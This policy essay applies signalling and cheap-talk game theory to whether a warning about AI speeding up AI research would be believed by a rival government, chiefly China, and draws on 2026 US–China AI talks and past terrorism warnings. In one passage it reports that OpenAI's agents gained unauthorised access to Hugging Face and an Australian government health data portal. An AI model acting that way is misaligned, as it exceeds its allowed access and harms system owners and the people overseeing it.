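# Making a Warning About Accelerating AI Credible to a Rival Government

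## What the warning claims and why a rival may doubt it

The United States and China lead in artificial intelligence, and each government treats the technology as a source of economic and military strength. In 2026 American companies began to report that their AI systems were doing a noticeable part of the research behind the next generation. If this speeds up progress, governments will have less time than they planned to deal with accidents, misuse and military uses, and one may want to warn the other. The rival has good reasons to doubt such a warning, because it concerns work inside closed laboratories and comes from a competitor that would benefit if the rival held back in response.

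Signalling theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies situations in which one party has private knowledge and another has reason to distrust what it says. In its terms, the government that gives the warning is the sender, and the rival that must decide whether to believe it is the receiver. In the autumn of 2026 the obvious sender was Washington, since most of the public evidence came from American companies. But the theory would apply equally to Beijing, which would meet the same disbelief in Washington if a Chinese laboratory saw the effect first.

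### AI acceleration and the evidence for it

AI acceleration means that AI progress speeds up because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Speedups from buying more chips or hiring more people are not AI acceleration. AI systems may take over much of the work without speeding up progress much, because the work left to people may set the pace. Suppose AI systems instantly finish a quarter of the steps in a research project, while people do the rest one after another at their old speed. The project then takes 75% as long, which makes it about 1.33 times as fast. To double the speed in this simple setting, AI systems would have to finish half of the steps instantly.

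A much stronger claim is that AI progress has become self-sustaining. Suppose each unit of progress leads to *r* further units, because better systems make research more productive. If *r* is 0.5, one unit leads to half a unit, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. If *r* is 1 or more, the additions never shrink, and progress sustains itself. AI can speed up AI research even when *r* is well below 1, so a receiver that hears "AI is speeding up AI research" needs to ask which of the two claims the sender is making.

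Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build the systems. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published an index of the share of its own AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. That claim also rests on the company's own measurements, and the trade publication Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

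Both results describe who does the work, not how fast AI improves. The findings on speed are more modest. Anthropic itself found no sustained doubling of pace that it could attribute to AI. A paper led by Tom Cunningham of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, finds that the feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining. Neither finding rules out a smaller effect, such as a speed-up of 1.3 times or an *r* of 0.5. A later public statement from the industry adds more alarm than data. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay titled "Superintelligence is Arriving", which VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes as a warning about growing capabilities and the loss of human control.

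A careful sender in late 2026 could claim that AI systems do a fast-growing share of the research at a leading company, and that progress there is probably somewhat faster as a result. Public evidence would not support a claim that progress has doubled in speed or that the research now runs by itself. The receiver has reason to doubt even the careful claim, because the companies that supply the numbers gain customers and investors by appearing to be ahead, and nobody outside them can repeat the measurements.

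### Three claims in one warning

A government that warns a rival about AI acceleration normally makes three claims. The first is that AI systems are speeding up AI research. The second is about how far ahead of the rival it is. The third is about what it will do with the faster progress and what it wants the rival to do in return. The rival can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

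A rival may doubt the factual claim without suspecting a lie. Officials may pass on in good faith what a company has told them, and the company may have overestimated itself. Because the evidence is disputed, the rival could easily conclude that the sender's government is sincere but wrong.

The same fact has different consequences for a receiver that is behind and one that is level. Suppose the sender is six months ahead, and AI acceleration lets it do in one year what used to take eighteen months, while the receiver continues at the old pace. After that year, the lead has grown to twelve months of work. If the receiver's laboratories speed up as much, the lead stays at six. A receiver may therefore believe every claim about the research and still not be alarmed, because it thinks its own laboratories are close behind and will get the same benefit.

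American statements do not establish how far the United States leads China in AI. President Trump said on 20 November that the United States was leading and China was second, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official on relations with China, said the same day that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chip stack, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, described a narrower lead to a panel. VOA reported him as saying that the United States keeps an advantage but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. A Chinese official who shares McGuire's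 view will discount any warning that assumes a long lead.

Intention is the hardest of the three to establish because laboratory records don't contain it. In the week when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had also set up the two countries' AI dialogue with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. A Chinese official could accept that AI acceleration is real and that America is ahead, and still suspect that talk of shared danger is meant to support the chip controls. Asia Times reported a related suspicion before the September summit, when Chinese state media interpreted the American call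 for AI talks as fear of losing the race.

These doubts compound. Suppose the receiver gives the fact a 90% chance, the position a 60% chance if the fact holds, and the stated intention a 50% chance if both hold. The chance that the whole warning is sound is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%. Perfect proof of the fact would raise that only to 30%, but perfect proof of the intention would raise it to 54%. Proving its intention would therefore help the sender more than producing further technical evidence.

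How much the receiver has to believe depends on what the sender asks for. A receiver that only wants to strengthen its emergency planning needs to believe little beyond the warning's factual claim. If the sender asks the receiver to restrict its laboratories, it also has to believe that the sender will not use the pause to pull ahead.

### Types, and how far a warning should move belief

Signalling theory calls a sender's private situation its type. The receiver cannot see the type and has to infer it from what the sender does. Here the type has two parts, whether the acceleration is real and what the sender intends, which gives four combinations. A government may have seen real acceleration and want joint safety measures, or have seen it and want to exploit the receiver's caution. It may also have seen no real acceleration and yet issue the warning, out of a mistake or for advantage. (Position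 belongs to the private situation as well, though a receiver can see part of it in released models and published test results.)

All four may send the same message. How much the message should change the receiver's mind follows from Bayes' rule, the formula of probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Its odds form is the easiest to use:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × (chance of the warning if the claim is true ÷ chance of the warning if the claim is false)

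The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For the claim of fact alone, suppose the receiver's analysts start with a 10% belief that AI acceleration is real, which means odds of 1 to 9. They think a sender who had really seen acceleration would issue a warning 80% of the time, since some senders would keep quiet to protect a lead. They also think the same sender would issue the warning 60% of the time if there were no acceleration, because it would want its rival to slow down either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33, so the odds become 4 to 27. The warning should therefore raise the analysts' belief only slightly, from 10% to about 13%.

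Now suppose that the sender would issue the warning only 8% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 10, the odds become 10 to 9, and belief rises to about 53%, even though the warning's wording, the starting belief and the 80% chance of issuing the warning if it were true are unchanged.

| Warning sent if true | Warning sent if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
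| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 13% | 5% |
| 100% | 60% | 1.67 | 16% | 0% |
| 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 23% | 3% |
| 80% | 8% | 10 | 53% | 2% |
| 80% | 1% | 80 | 90% | 2% |

*Belief that AI acceleration is real, starting from 10%. Illustrative figures.*

In the second row, a sender that promises always to report real acceleration, and keeps the promise, gains only three percentage points over the first row. Nearly all the room for improvement is in the column of false warnings. Credibility depends on how often the sender would give the warning if it were false, so a more emphatic text or a more senior signatory helps only if it lowers that rate.

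The warning's credibility depends on the receiver's estimate of how often the sender gives false warnings. A government that would never send a false warning still faces the 13% if its rival's analysts believe the 60%. The sender therefore has to make false warnings rare and let the receiver see that they are rare.

Honest mistakes count as false warnings too. Suppose a sender never lies, but its laboratories wrongly report AI acceleration in 20% of the cases where there is none. If it warns in 80% of the cases where acceleration is real, its likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, and its warning raises the receiver's belief in acceleration from 10% to about 31%. Proving its sincerity cannot raise that figure, because the calculation already assumes the sender is honest. The quality of the companies' self-measurement therefore matters for diplomacy as well as science.

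The receiver's starting belief also has a large effect. If it were 2% instead of 10%, the sender in the fourth row of the table would raise it only to about 17%. A receiver whose own scientists have already seen signs of acceleration at home needs much less persuading than one that first hears the idea from a rival.

### The AI incident channel of September 2026

Washington and Beijing have since agreed to hold talks where some AI warnings could be raised. Their last official AI dialogue had been in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), and Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new one. On 20 September, after talks with He Lifeng in New York, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He spoke of moving "from opaque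 to more transparency", Sedensky reported in *Bessent* (2026) for the Associated Press. China's commerce ministry said the first session of the dialogue was part of that round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so the AI talks began as part of a negotiation about tariffs.

The agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI-related risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House fact sheet lists the same two items under other names, including the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for the first. It also records an agreement to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI. Beijing's account still uses "AI".

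Berkowitz, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), noted at once that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, as of 17 November, public materials still did not say who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count.

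Three specialists suggested answers to VOA. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said the trigger would likely be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. OpenAI's agents had already done this to the AI platform Hugging Face and to an Australian government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had in mind incidents that gravely harm people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said that both leaders should quickly hear of any incident involving nuclear command.

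Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them, and technical staff would have to run the link. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, an endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

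None of the proposed triggers fits AI acceleration. A break-in or a hospital outage happens on a particular date and often leaves traces on the receiver's own networks. A 30% speedup in research has no specific date and damages nothing abroad, so the receiver has only the sender's account of it. Sisson's category of unexpected behaviour during AI research comes closest, but a company's research could speed up for a year without any such incident. Under these definitions, a warning about acceleration would belong in the dialogue. Experts told VOA that a modest success there would be an exchange of information about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's assessment of AI risks. A claim about acceleration would fit best under the risk assessments, which neither side has proposed any way to check.

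Bessent said before the November meetings that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called there for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The readout does not mention the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent said the day after the meeting that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included this.

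The November round of the dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. The Taiwanese daily UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed the 27th as its date and were preparing it within their trade consultations. On 24 November a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), still described the round as upcoming. Reporting up to that day included no result from the round and no published definition of an incident.

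## Cheap talk: what words alone can convey

If either delegation raises AI acceleration in the dialogue, it will begin by saying that acceleration is happening. The other side's officials will then have to decide how much to believe the claim before anyone has shown evidence or given up anything to make it. Game theorists have studied this situation since the early 1980s and found that words between rivals can convey something as long as the two sides' interests overlap, and that the most alarming words are usually the vaguest.

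### What makes talk cheap

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use the term for messages that cost nothing to send, that bind nobody and that the listener cannot verify. An American official who tells a Chinese counterpart that AI systems have sped up research at an American company by 30% is engaging in cheap talk, as is a Chinese official who says the same about a laboratory in Hangzhou.

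*Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) defines cheap talk as signaling in which the players' preferences do not depend directly on the signals. The players still care about what the other side does in response. A government that halts a large project because of a false warning loses a great deal, and the sender may gain or lose too.

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, but much cheap talk is true. Cheap talk removes one penalty for lying, but it does not give anyone a reason to lie. A promise, which is a statement about the speaker's own future conduct, is cheap talk if the speaker can break it without penalty, and stops being cheap talk once a law or treaty attaches one. A costly signal works because sending it is harder to justify for a dishonest sender than for an honest one.

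Evidence that the receiver can test differs from cheap talk. *Signaling Games* describes a verifiable-information game as one in which each type of sender has a signal that only that type can send. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* makes the same distinction between models in which people can withhold information but not lie and models of cheap talk, in which every sender can say anything. With words alone, a government that has seen no acceleration can give the same warning as one that has seen a great deal.

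### The Crawford and Sobel model

If sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender tells the truth and the receiver believes it. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver should ignore everything it hears. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, MIT lecture notes on cheap talk, credits Thomas Schelling with noting this contrast in 1960. Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied the cases between these extremes in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

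Applied to an AI warning, their model has a state, θ, which is the severity of the acceleration on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst case that anyone takes seriously). The sender knows θ. The receiver does not, and starts out regarding every value as equally likely. After hearing the message, the receiver chooses how much to restrain its own AI work, a level *a* that also runs from 0 to 1. It wants restraint to match severity, so its ideal is *a* = θ. The sender always wants a little more, *a* = θ + *b*, where *b* is the sender's bias. Both sides know *b*. Each loses by the square of the distance from its ideal:

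receiver's payoff = −(*a* − θ)²

sender's payoff = −(*a* − θ − *b*)²

If *b* = 0.05 and the receiver believed any number the sender gave, a sender that saw a severity of 0.40 would report 0.45 and get exactly the restraint it wanted. The receiver would learn to subtract 0.05, the sender would then add another 0.05, and the reports would soon be uninformative. Farrell and Rabin point out that this spiral depends on assuming that messages have precise meanings. If the receiver draws only one of a few broad conclusions, the sender may find that the next conclusion up is too big an exaggeration to be worth it.

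An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. In this model, every equilibrium divides the scale into intervals, and the sender reveals only which interval the severity is in. The receiver responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval. The original proof of the interval result contained errors, but Kono and Kandori (2021) confirmed the theorem and repaired the proof in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*.

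The boundaries follow from one condition. A sender whose severity lies exactly on a cut-off must be indifferent between the messages on either side of it. Its ideal is therefore halfway between the two responses. Call three neighbouring cut-offs *t*₀, *t*₁ and *t*₂. The responses are (*t*₀ + *t*₁)/2 and (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2, and the ideal of the sender at *t*₁ is *t*₁ + *b*. Setting the ideal halfway between the responses gives

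*t*₂ − *t*₁ = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + 4*b*

Each interval is 4*b* wider than the one below it, or 0.2 wider when *b* = 0.05. Three intervals have widths *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so *w* is about 0.133. The cut-offs are 0.133 and 0.467, and the receiver responds with restraint of 0.067, 0.30 or 0.733. A fourth interval won't fit because the extra widths alone (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6) add up to more than 1.

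The sender that saw 0.40 now has no reason to exaggerate. It wants restraint of 0.45. The middle message produces 0.30, which is 0.15 too little, and the top message produces 0.733, which is 0.283 too much, so the sender truthfully sends the middle message.

The top message tells the receiver only that severity is above 0.467. A sender that sees moderately serious acceleration (0.5) and one that sees a near-worst case (0.95) send the same alarm and get the same restraint of 0.733. Adding a stronger phrase for true emergencies doesn't help. If the two governments agreed that "extreme" meant a severity above 0.9, and the receiver responded with restraint of 0.95, every sender that saw a severity above about 0.79 would prefer "extreme" to the ordinary alarm. The receiver would notice and lower its response, which would make the word attractive to senders seeing still milder cases.

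When a sender wants more restraint than the receiver does, its most alarming messages are the least precise. A sender whose assessment falls just below a cut-off will exaggerate unless the response to the higher message is stronger than it wants. The response is that strong because the higher message covers a wide range of danger levels. The sender has little reason to understate the danger, so the receiver can take "there is hardly anything to see" almost literally.

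A larger bias *b* leaves fewer possible messages, since *N* messages are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. Heller (2026), in *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, computed the most informative equilibrium for a range of biases, and the table uses his counts and error figures.

| Bias *b* | Possible messages | Severity at which the loudest alarm begins | Fall in the receiver's average squared error, compared with no talk |
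| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.64 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 | 0% |

*Most informative equilibrium, with all severities equally likely at the start.*

At a bias of 0.05, words alone remove four fifths of the receiver's error. At 0.20, the sender can still say only "almost nothing" or "something", and at 0.25 words convey nothing. Different starting beliefs would move the cut-offs, and the intervals might not widen so regularly, but the sender would still be able to describe the situation only in broad ranges.

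The bias gains the sender nothing on average, because the receiver corrects for the sender's wish for a stronger response. With *b* = 0.05, the three responses, weighted by how often each occurs, average 0.5, which is also the average severity. The bias only makes the messages vaguer, which hurts both sides. Wolitzky's notes show that with these payoffs, sender and receiver both prefer the equilibrium that conveys more.

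Talk may also convey nothing. If the receiver ignores all talk, the sender has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the receiver is then right to ignore them. This "babbling" equilibrium exists in every cheap-talk game. Farrell and Rabin think it is absurd between people who share a language and have something to gain from talking, since listeners normally start with the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Wolitzky also gives a formal argument against it, taken from work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel. A sender that sees no acceleration would gain by saying so, and since everyone knows it is biased towards alarm, the receiver should believe the admission. In the example above, only the three-message equilibrium survives this argument. Two governments that have distrusted each other for decades could still end up babbling, because the argument assumes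 that the receiver listens in good faith to at least that admission.

### What makes the bias large or small

The bias is the gap between the restraint the sender wants and the restraint the receiver would choose if it knew everything the sender knows. If a fully informed China would cut its largest training runs by 20% and the United States wants a 45% cut, the bias is 0.25 and American words alone convey no information.

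Several features of the AI case increase the sender's bias. A sender that is ahead gains customers and military advantage when its rival slows down, while the losses fall on the rival. The bias grows if the sender restricts the rival's supply of chips in the same month as the warning, since the rival can see that the sender wants it to have less AI whatever the danger. Officials who regard AI as a race with one winner want the rival to stop entirely, however severe the danger is, so their bias isn't a small fixed amount. According to Wolitzky's notes, no equilibrium conveys any information when the sender always wants the highest response.

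Shared danger brings the two governments' interests closer together. If an AI system in a Chinese laboratory could get out of control and attack networks worldwide, Washington would want Beijing to take precautions for roughly the same reasons Beijing would. A sender that offers to match every restriction has less reason to ask for too much restraint, because it would be bound by the excess too. Interests also align more closely on some requests than others. Each government should want to keep AI out of its own nuclear launch decisions about as much as its rival wants it to, whereas limits on computing power affect their relative strength.

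The bias can also be negative. A government whose leaders dislike regulation, or that fears a warning would make its rival speed up, may want the receiver to do less than the receiver would choose if it knew all the facts. The intervals are then reversed. With *b* = −0.05, the loudest alarm means a severity above 0.87, and the calmest message covers severities up to 0.53. An alarm from a government that usually plays down the risks of AI is therefore more informative than the same words from one that has long called for restrictions.

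The model assumes that both sides know *b*, the sender's bias. In practice the receiver has to guess the sender's motives, and a sender with a small bias is worse off if the receiver thinks it is large. Reducing the bias does not make the sender's words more useful until the receiver notices.

Talk can work even when the sender always wants more restraint. Wolitzky's notes describe a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good it sells, so it can honestly say which is better. Doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a government that wants its rival to be more careful, and doesn't mind how, could credibly say whether automated research or stolen models worry it more. The rival would learn which danger worries the government more, but not how worried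 to be about either. Wolitzky doubts that this result is robust, because it depends on the sender being exactly indifferent between the options. A sender that gained slightly more from limits on research than from better security would always say that research worried it more.

### Who would want the warning believed

In Farrell and Rabin's opening example, a job applicant, Sally, has either high or low ability and enjoys a demanding job only if she can do it. If her ability is high, her payoff is 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the easy one, and if it is low she gets 0 and 1. She wants the employer to think her ability is high if and only if it is, so the employer can simply ask her. Farrell and Rabin call a claim like hers self-signalling. They then make the demanding job pay better, so that a low-ability Sally also gets 2 from it, against 1 from the easy job. She would now claim high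 ability whatever the truth, and the employer would learn nothing from the claim.

A receiver can apply the same test to a warning about AI acceleration by asking whether a sender that had seen acceleration would want to be believed, and whether a sender that had seen none would also want to be believed. The answers depend on what the receiver would do if it believed the warning.

If the rival government would respond to the warning by restricting its own laboratories, a bluffing sender gains at least as much as an honest one, so the warning is not credible on its own. If the rival would only update its emergency plans and watch its own laboratories for similar signs, a bluffer gains almost nothing, while an honest sender gains some safety. The warning is therefore more credible when the expected response is modest.

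If the receiver would respond to a warning by racing, and assign its best engineers to automate research, a bluff would hurt the sender, so the receiver can rule out most bluffs. An honest sender might also keep quiet to avoid provoking a race. A warning sent anyway would have to come from a government that feared the acceleration more than it feared a faster rival, or one that had misjudged how the rival would react.

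Farrell and Rabin apply a further test to statements about what the speaker will do, such as a promise to slow down if the other side does. Such a statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep its word once the listener believed it. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. If the two governments were in that position, neither could talk the other into a mutual pause.

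The outlook is better if each side would choose restraint as long as it expected the other to do the same. The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A hunter who has convinced her partner that she will hunt stag wants to do so, because 9 is more than 8, so the statement is self-committing. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants her partner to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. The economist Robert Aumann argued that talk is therefore useless here. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would help a good deal in practice. For two governments considering a pause, a lot depends on which of these games they think they are playing. Even in a stag hunt, a government that secretly planned to continue would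 make the same speech in favour of pausing.

### A reputation for honest diplomacy

The argument so far assumes that the two sides meet only once, but governments deal with each other for decades. The political scientist Anne Sartori builds a theory of diplomacy on this fact in *The Might of the Pen* (2002). She treats diplomatic statements as cheap talk within an endlessly repeated game, in which similar states meet over a series of different disputes. A state that its rivals catch bluffing finds it harder to communicate afterwards and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future. The risk of this loss can make honesty worthwhile even though a false statement carries no direct penalty.

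Suppose a false warning about AI would gain a government 10 units of benefit, and its rival's trust is worth 3 units a year. If the rival discovers the falsehood, it stops listening for four years, and the government loses 12 units. With a 90% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 10.8 units, so the government does better by staying honest, but with a 30% chance the expected loss is only 3.6 units, so it does better by giving the false warning.

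False warnings about AI are hard to expose. A government that falsely announces a troop movement will usually look dishonest within weeks. One that exaggerates how fast its companies' AI research is moving may never be caught, since a slower year than it predicted could have many causes. The large potential gain from lying also makes these warnings less credible. If leaders believe that the next few years of AI will permanently settle the balance of power, they will care little about losing trust afterwards, and a rival that knows they think this way will discount their warnings even if their record is spotless.

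There is some evidence that a reputation carries over to a new subject. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) found that states' past actions are closely connected to whether they later face new disputes, and that the effect extends beyond the circumstances of the original dispute. However, the study is about how states behaved in earlier conflicts, not whether they told the truth. Sartori's later working paper, *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (2016), models a limit on carry-over. It finds that when a state's willingness to fight is very likely to differ from one dispute to the next, defenders do not gain reputations for resolve that affect later challengers. Some chance of change, though, makes states invest more in their reputations, because they expect to need them later.

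A government's honesty about one subject is weak evidence of its honesty about another if it has much more reason to lie about the second. The United States could tell the truth about a hundred computer intrusions and still have a special reason to exaggerate AI acceleration. Neither government has a public record of warning the other about acceleration, so the credibility of the first such warning will have to come from the sender's record on other subjects.

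### Terrorism warnings between hostile states

Warnings about terrorism are a useful test of what words alone can convey, because a hostile state sometimes sends them without asking for anything in return. In December 2017, relations between the United States and Russia were already bad, and American sanctions were in place over Crimea and election interference. That month the CIA warned Russia of a planned Islamic State attack in St Petersburg. Russia's security service, the FSB, arrested seven suspects and reported finding explosives and weapons. Vladimir Putin telephoned Donald Trump to thank him, and the Kremlin said the information had been enough to find the plotters. Two years later Putin thanked Trump again, for a tip that led to arrests over attacks planned for the New Year holidays.

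In early January 2024, two suicide bombers killed more than 90 people in the Iranian city of Kerman, at a ceremony for Qassem Soleimani, the general the United States had killed four years earlier. About three weeks later, American officials disclosed that they had privately warned Iran of an Islamic State attack, and said the warning was specific enough to be useful. This account comes from the United States, and the public record does not establish how Iran responded. Iran may have disbelieved the warning, or believed it and failed to find the bombers. The case shows that a state will warn an enemy, but it is poor evidence on whether the enemy listens.

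The third warning came on 7 March 2024, when the American embassy in Moscow told US citizens to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for 48 hours because extremists had imminent plans to attack. Washington later said it had also shared the information with the Russian authorities. On 19 March Putin publicly told FSB officials that such Western statements resembled "outright blackmail", meant to frighten Russians and destabilise the country. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow.

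Putin's services may have acted on the warning even though he dismissed it. The FSB's director, Alexander Bortnikov, said afterwards that they had responded to it but that the information had been general. The Washington Post reported that the Americans had named Crocus City Hall as a possible target. Bortnikov had an obvious interest in calling the tip vague once the attack had succeeded, and American officials had an interest in calling it precise.

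If Bortnikov was right, the Moscow warning differed from the 2017 one partly because it was harder to check. The St Petersburg tip began as words from a rival, but it led the FSB to particular people, and within days a search on Russian territory showed whether it was true. A tip about large gatherings somewhere in Moscow gives investigators much less to check.

Putin's words suggest a different explanation, because he attacked Washington's motive. By 2024 the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia, and he spoke two days after a presidential election he wanted to present as a show of national unity. Washington had asked for nothing, but he could still think it would gain if Russians were afraid. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, he thought the sender's bias had grown. The embassy had also issued its alert publicly, which made it easier to describe as propaganda. Sartori's theory fits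 the case less well, since two accurate tips should have made the third easier to believe.

American officials attributed both 2024 warnings to a 2015 directive. It requires US intelligence agencies that learn of a plan to kill or seriously harm someone to warn that person, even a foreigner. Such a duty gives the receiver an innocent explanation for why an enemy would send a warning. It makes true warnings more frequent, but it does much less to make warnings credible unless the receiver trusts the agencies not to use the duty as cover for false ones.

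Acting on a terrorism tip also requires little of the receiver. Suppose that an attack would be 100 times as bad for the receiver as carrying out extra searches, and that the searches would certainly stop it. The searches are then worthwhile if the receiver thinks the warning has more than a 1% chance of being true, so even a very distrustful government should carry them out. If restraining its AI laboratories were 30% as bad as the disaster it would prevent, the government would need to think the warning had more than a 30% chance of being true. A government can act on a terrorism tip while publicly calling it blackmail, but it can't shut down a large part of its AI industry over a warning it doesn't believe.

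A warning that an AI agent has broken into the receiver's networks is closer to the St Petersburg tip, because the receiver can check it against its own logs. Accurate notices of this kind through the incident channel would give each government a track record that the other could verify. The Russian case suggests that trust built on such a record might be fragile. By March 2024 Putin had thanked Washington twice for accurate warnings, but he called the next one blackmail.

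## Bluff and pretext as two separate suspicions

When Putin called the American embassy's alert blackmail, he was attacking Washington's purpose. Better evidence of a plot would not have answered him, because a hostile state can use a true warning to frighten people. A government that hears from its rival that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research may likewise suspect the rival's purpose, and it may also suspect that the claim is false. The sender needs to know which suspicion it faces, because evidence that settles one can leave the other unchanged.

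### False claims and self-serving claims

A bluff is a warning whose factual claim is false or exaggerated. Suppose an American company finds that its research runs 1.2 times as fast as before, and an American official tells Beijing that the speed has doubled. The company's records would expose this bluff.

A pretext is a warning, true or not, given to obtain restrictions that benefit the sender. If the company's research really had doubled in speed, and the official raised this to persuade Chinese laboratories to cancel their largest training runs while American ones went ahead, the warning would be a pretext even though it was accurate.

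Suppose Chinese analysts consider four explanations for an American warning, and American laboratories then open enough of their records to prove that the acceleration is real.

| Explanation of the warning | Belief before the proof | Belief after the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real acceleration, warning meant to reduce a shared danger | 20% | 40% |
| Real acceleration, warning meant to hold China back | 30% | 60% |
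| No acceleration, warning meant to hold China back | 40% | 0% |
| No acceleration, honest mistake | 10% | 0% |

*Illustrative figures.*

The proof rules out a bluff and doubles the analysts' belief that the warning is sound. But their belief that Washington wants to hold China back falls only from 70% to 60%, because a government with that aim could produce the same proof as one without it. In practice that belief might not fall at all, because a sender whose research is accelerating gets more done in a year than one whose research isn't, and so gains more from a year in which its rival stands still.

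The opposite mistake is to answer doubts about whether the speedup is real with promises of good intentions. If Beijing thinks an American company has overestimated its systems, a pledge to share the benefits of AI won't change its mind. The rival government's questions are a fairly good guide to its suspicions. Officials who fear a bluff ask how the company measured the speedup, and officials who fear a pretext ask about chips.

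### A warning heard as a boast or a threat

A receiver may also believe that AI is accelerating and conclude that the sender is announcing its own victory. The warning then sounds like a boast aimed at investors and voters, or a threat meant to make the receiver offer concessions while it still can.

American commentary makes this reading easy. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that the prevailing theory among the large American companies was that the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely a system that can do any intellectual task a person can) gets a system that keeps improving itself and leaves all competitors behind. Anyone who holds this theory would take "our AI systems have begun to improve themselves" to mean that the race is nearly over. On 13 September, a day after a prominent American warning about AI acceleration, Trump said he wanted to keep the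 American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Reuters' *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

Proof makes this problem worse. Good evidence makes a receiver that suspects a bluff more cooperative, but it makes one that hears a threat more frightened, and that receiver may speed up its own programme or hide it. The threatened receiver needs to know what the sender will do with its lead.

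It is hard to judge how many Chinese officials would hear the warning as a threat. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair" by Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the Chinese see several races rather than one and care most about putting AI to use across their economy. An official who thinks that way has less reason to fear losing a race to AGI.

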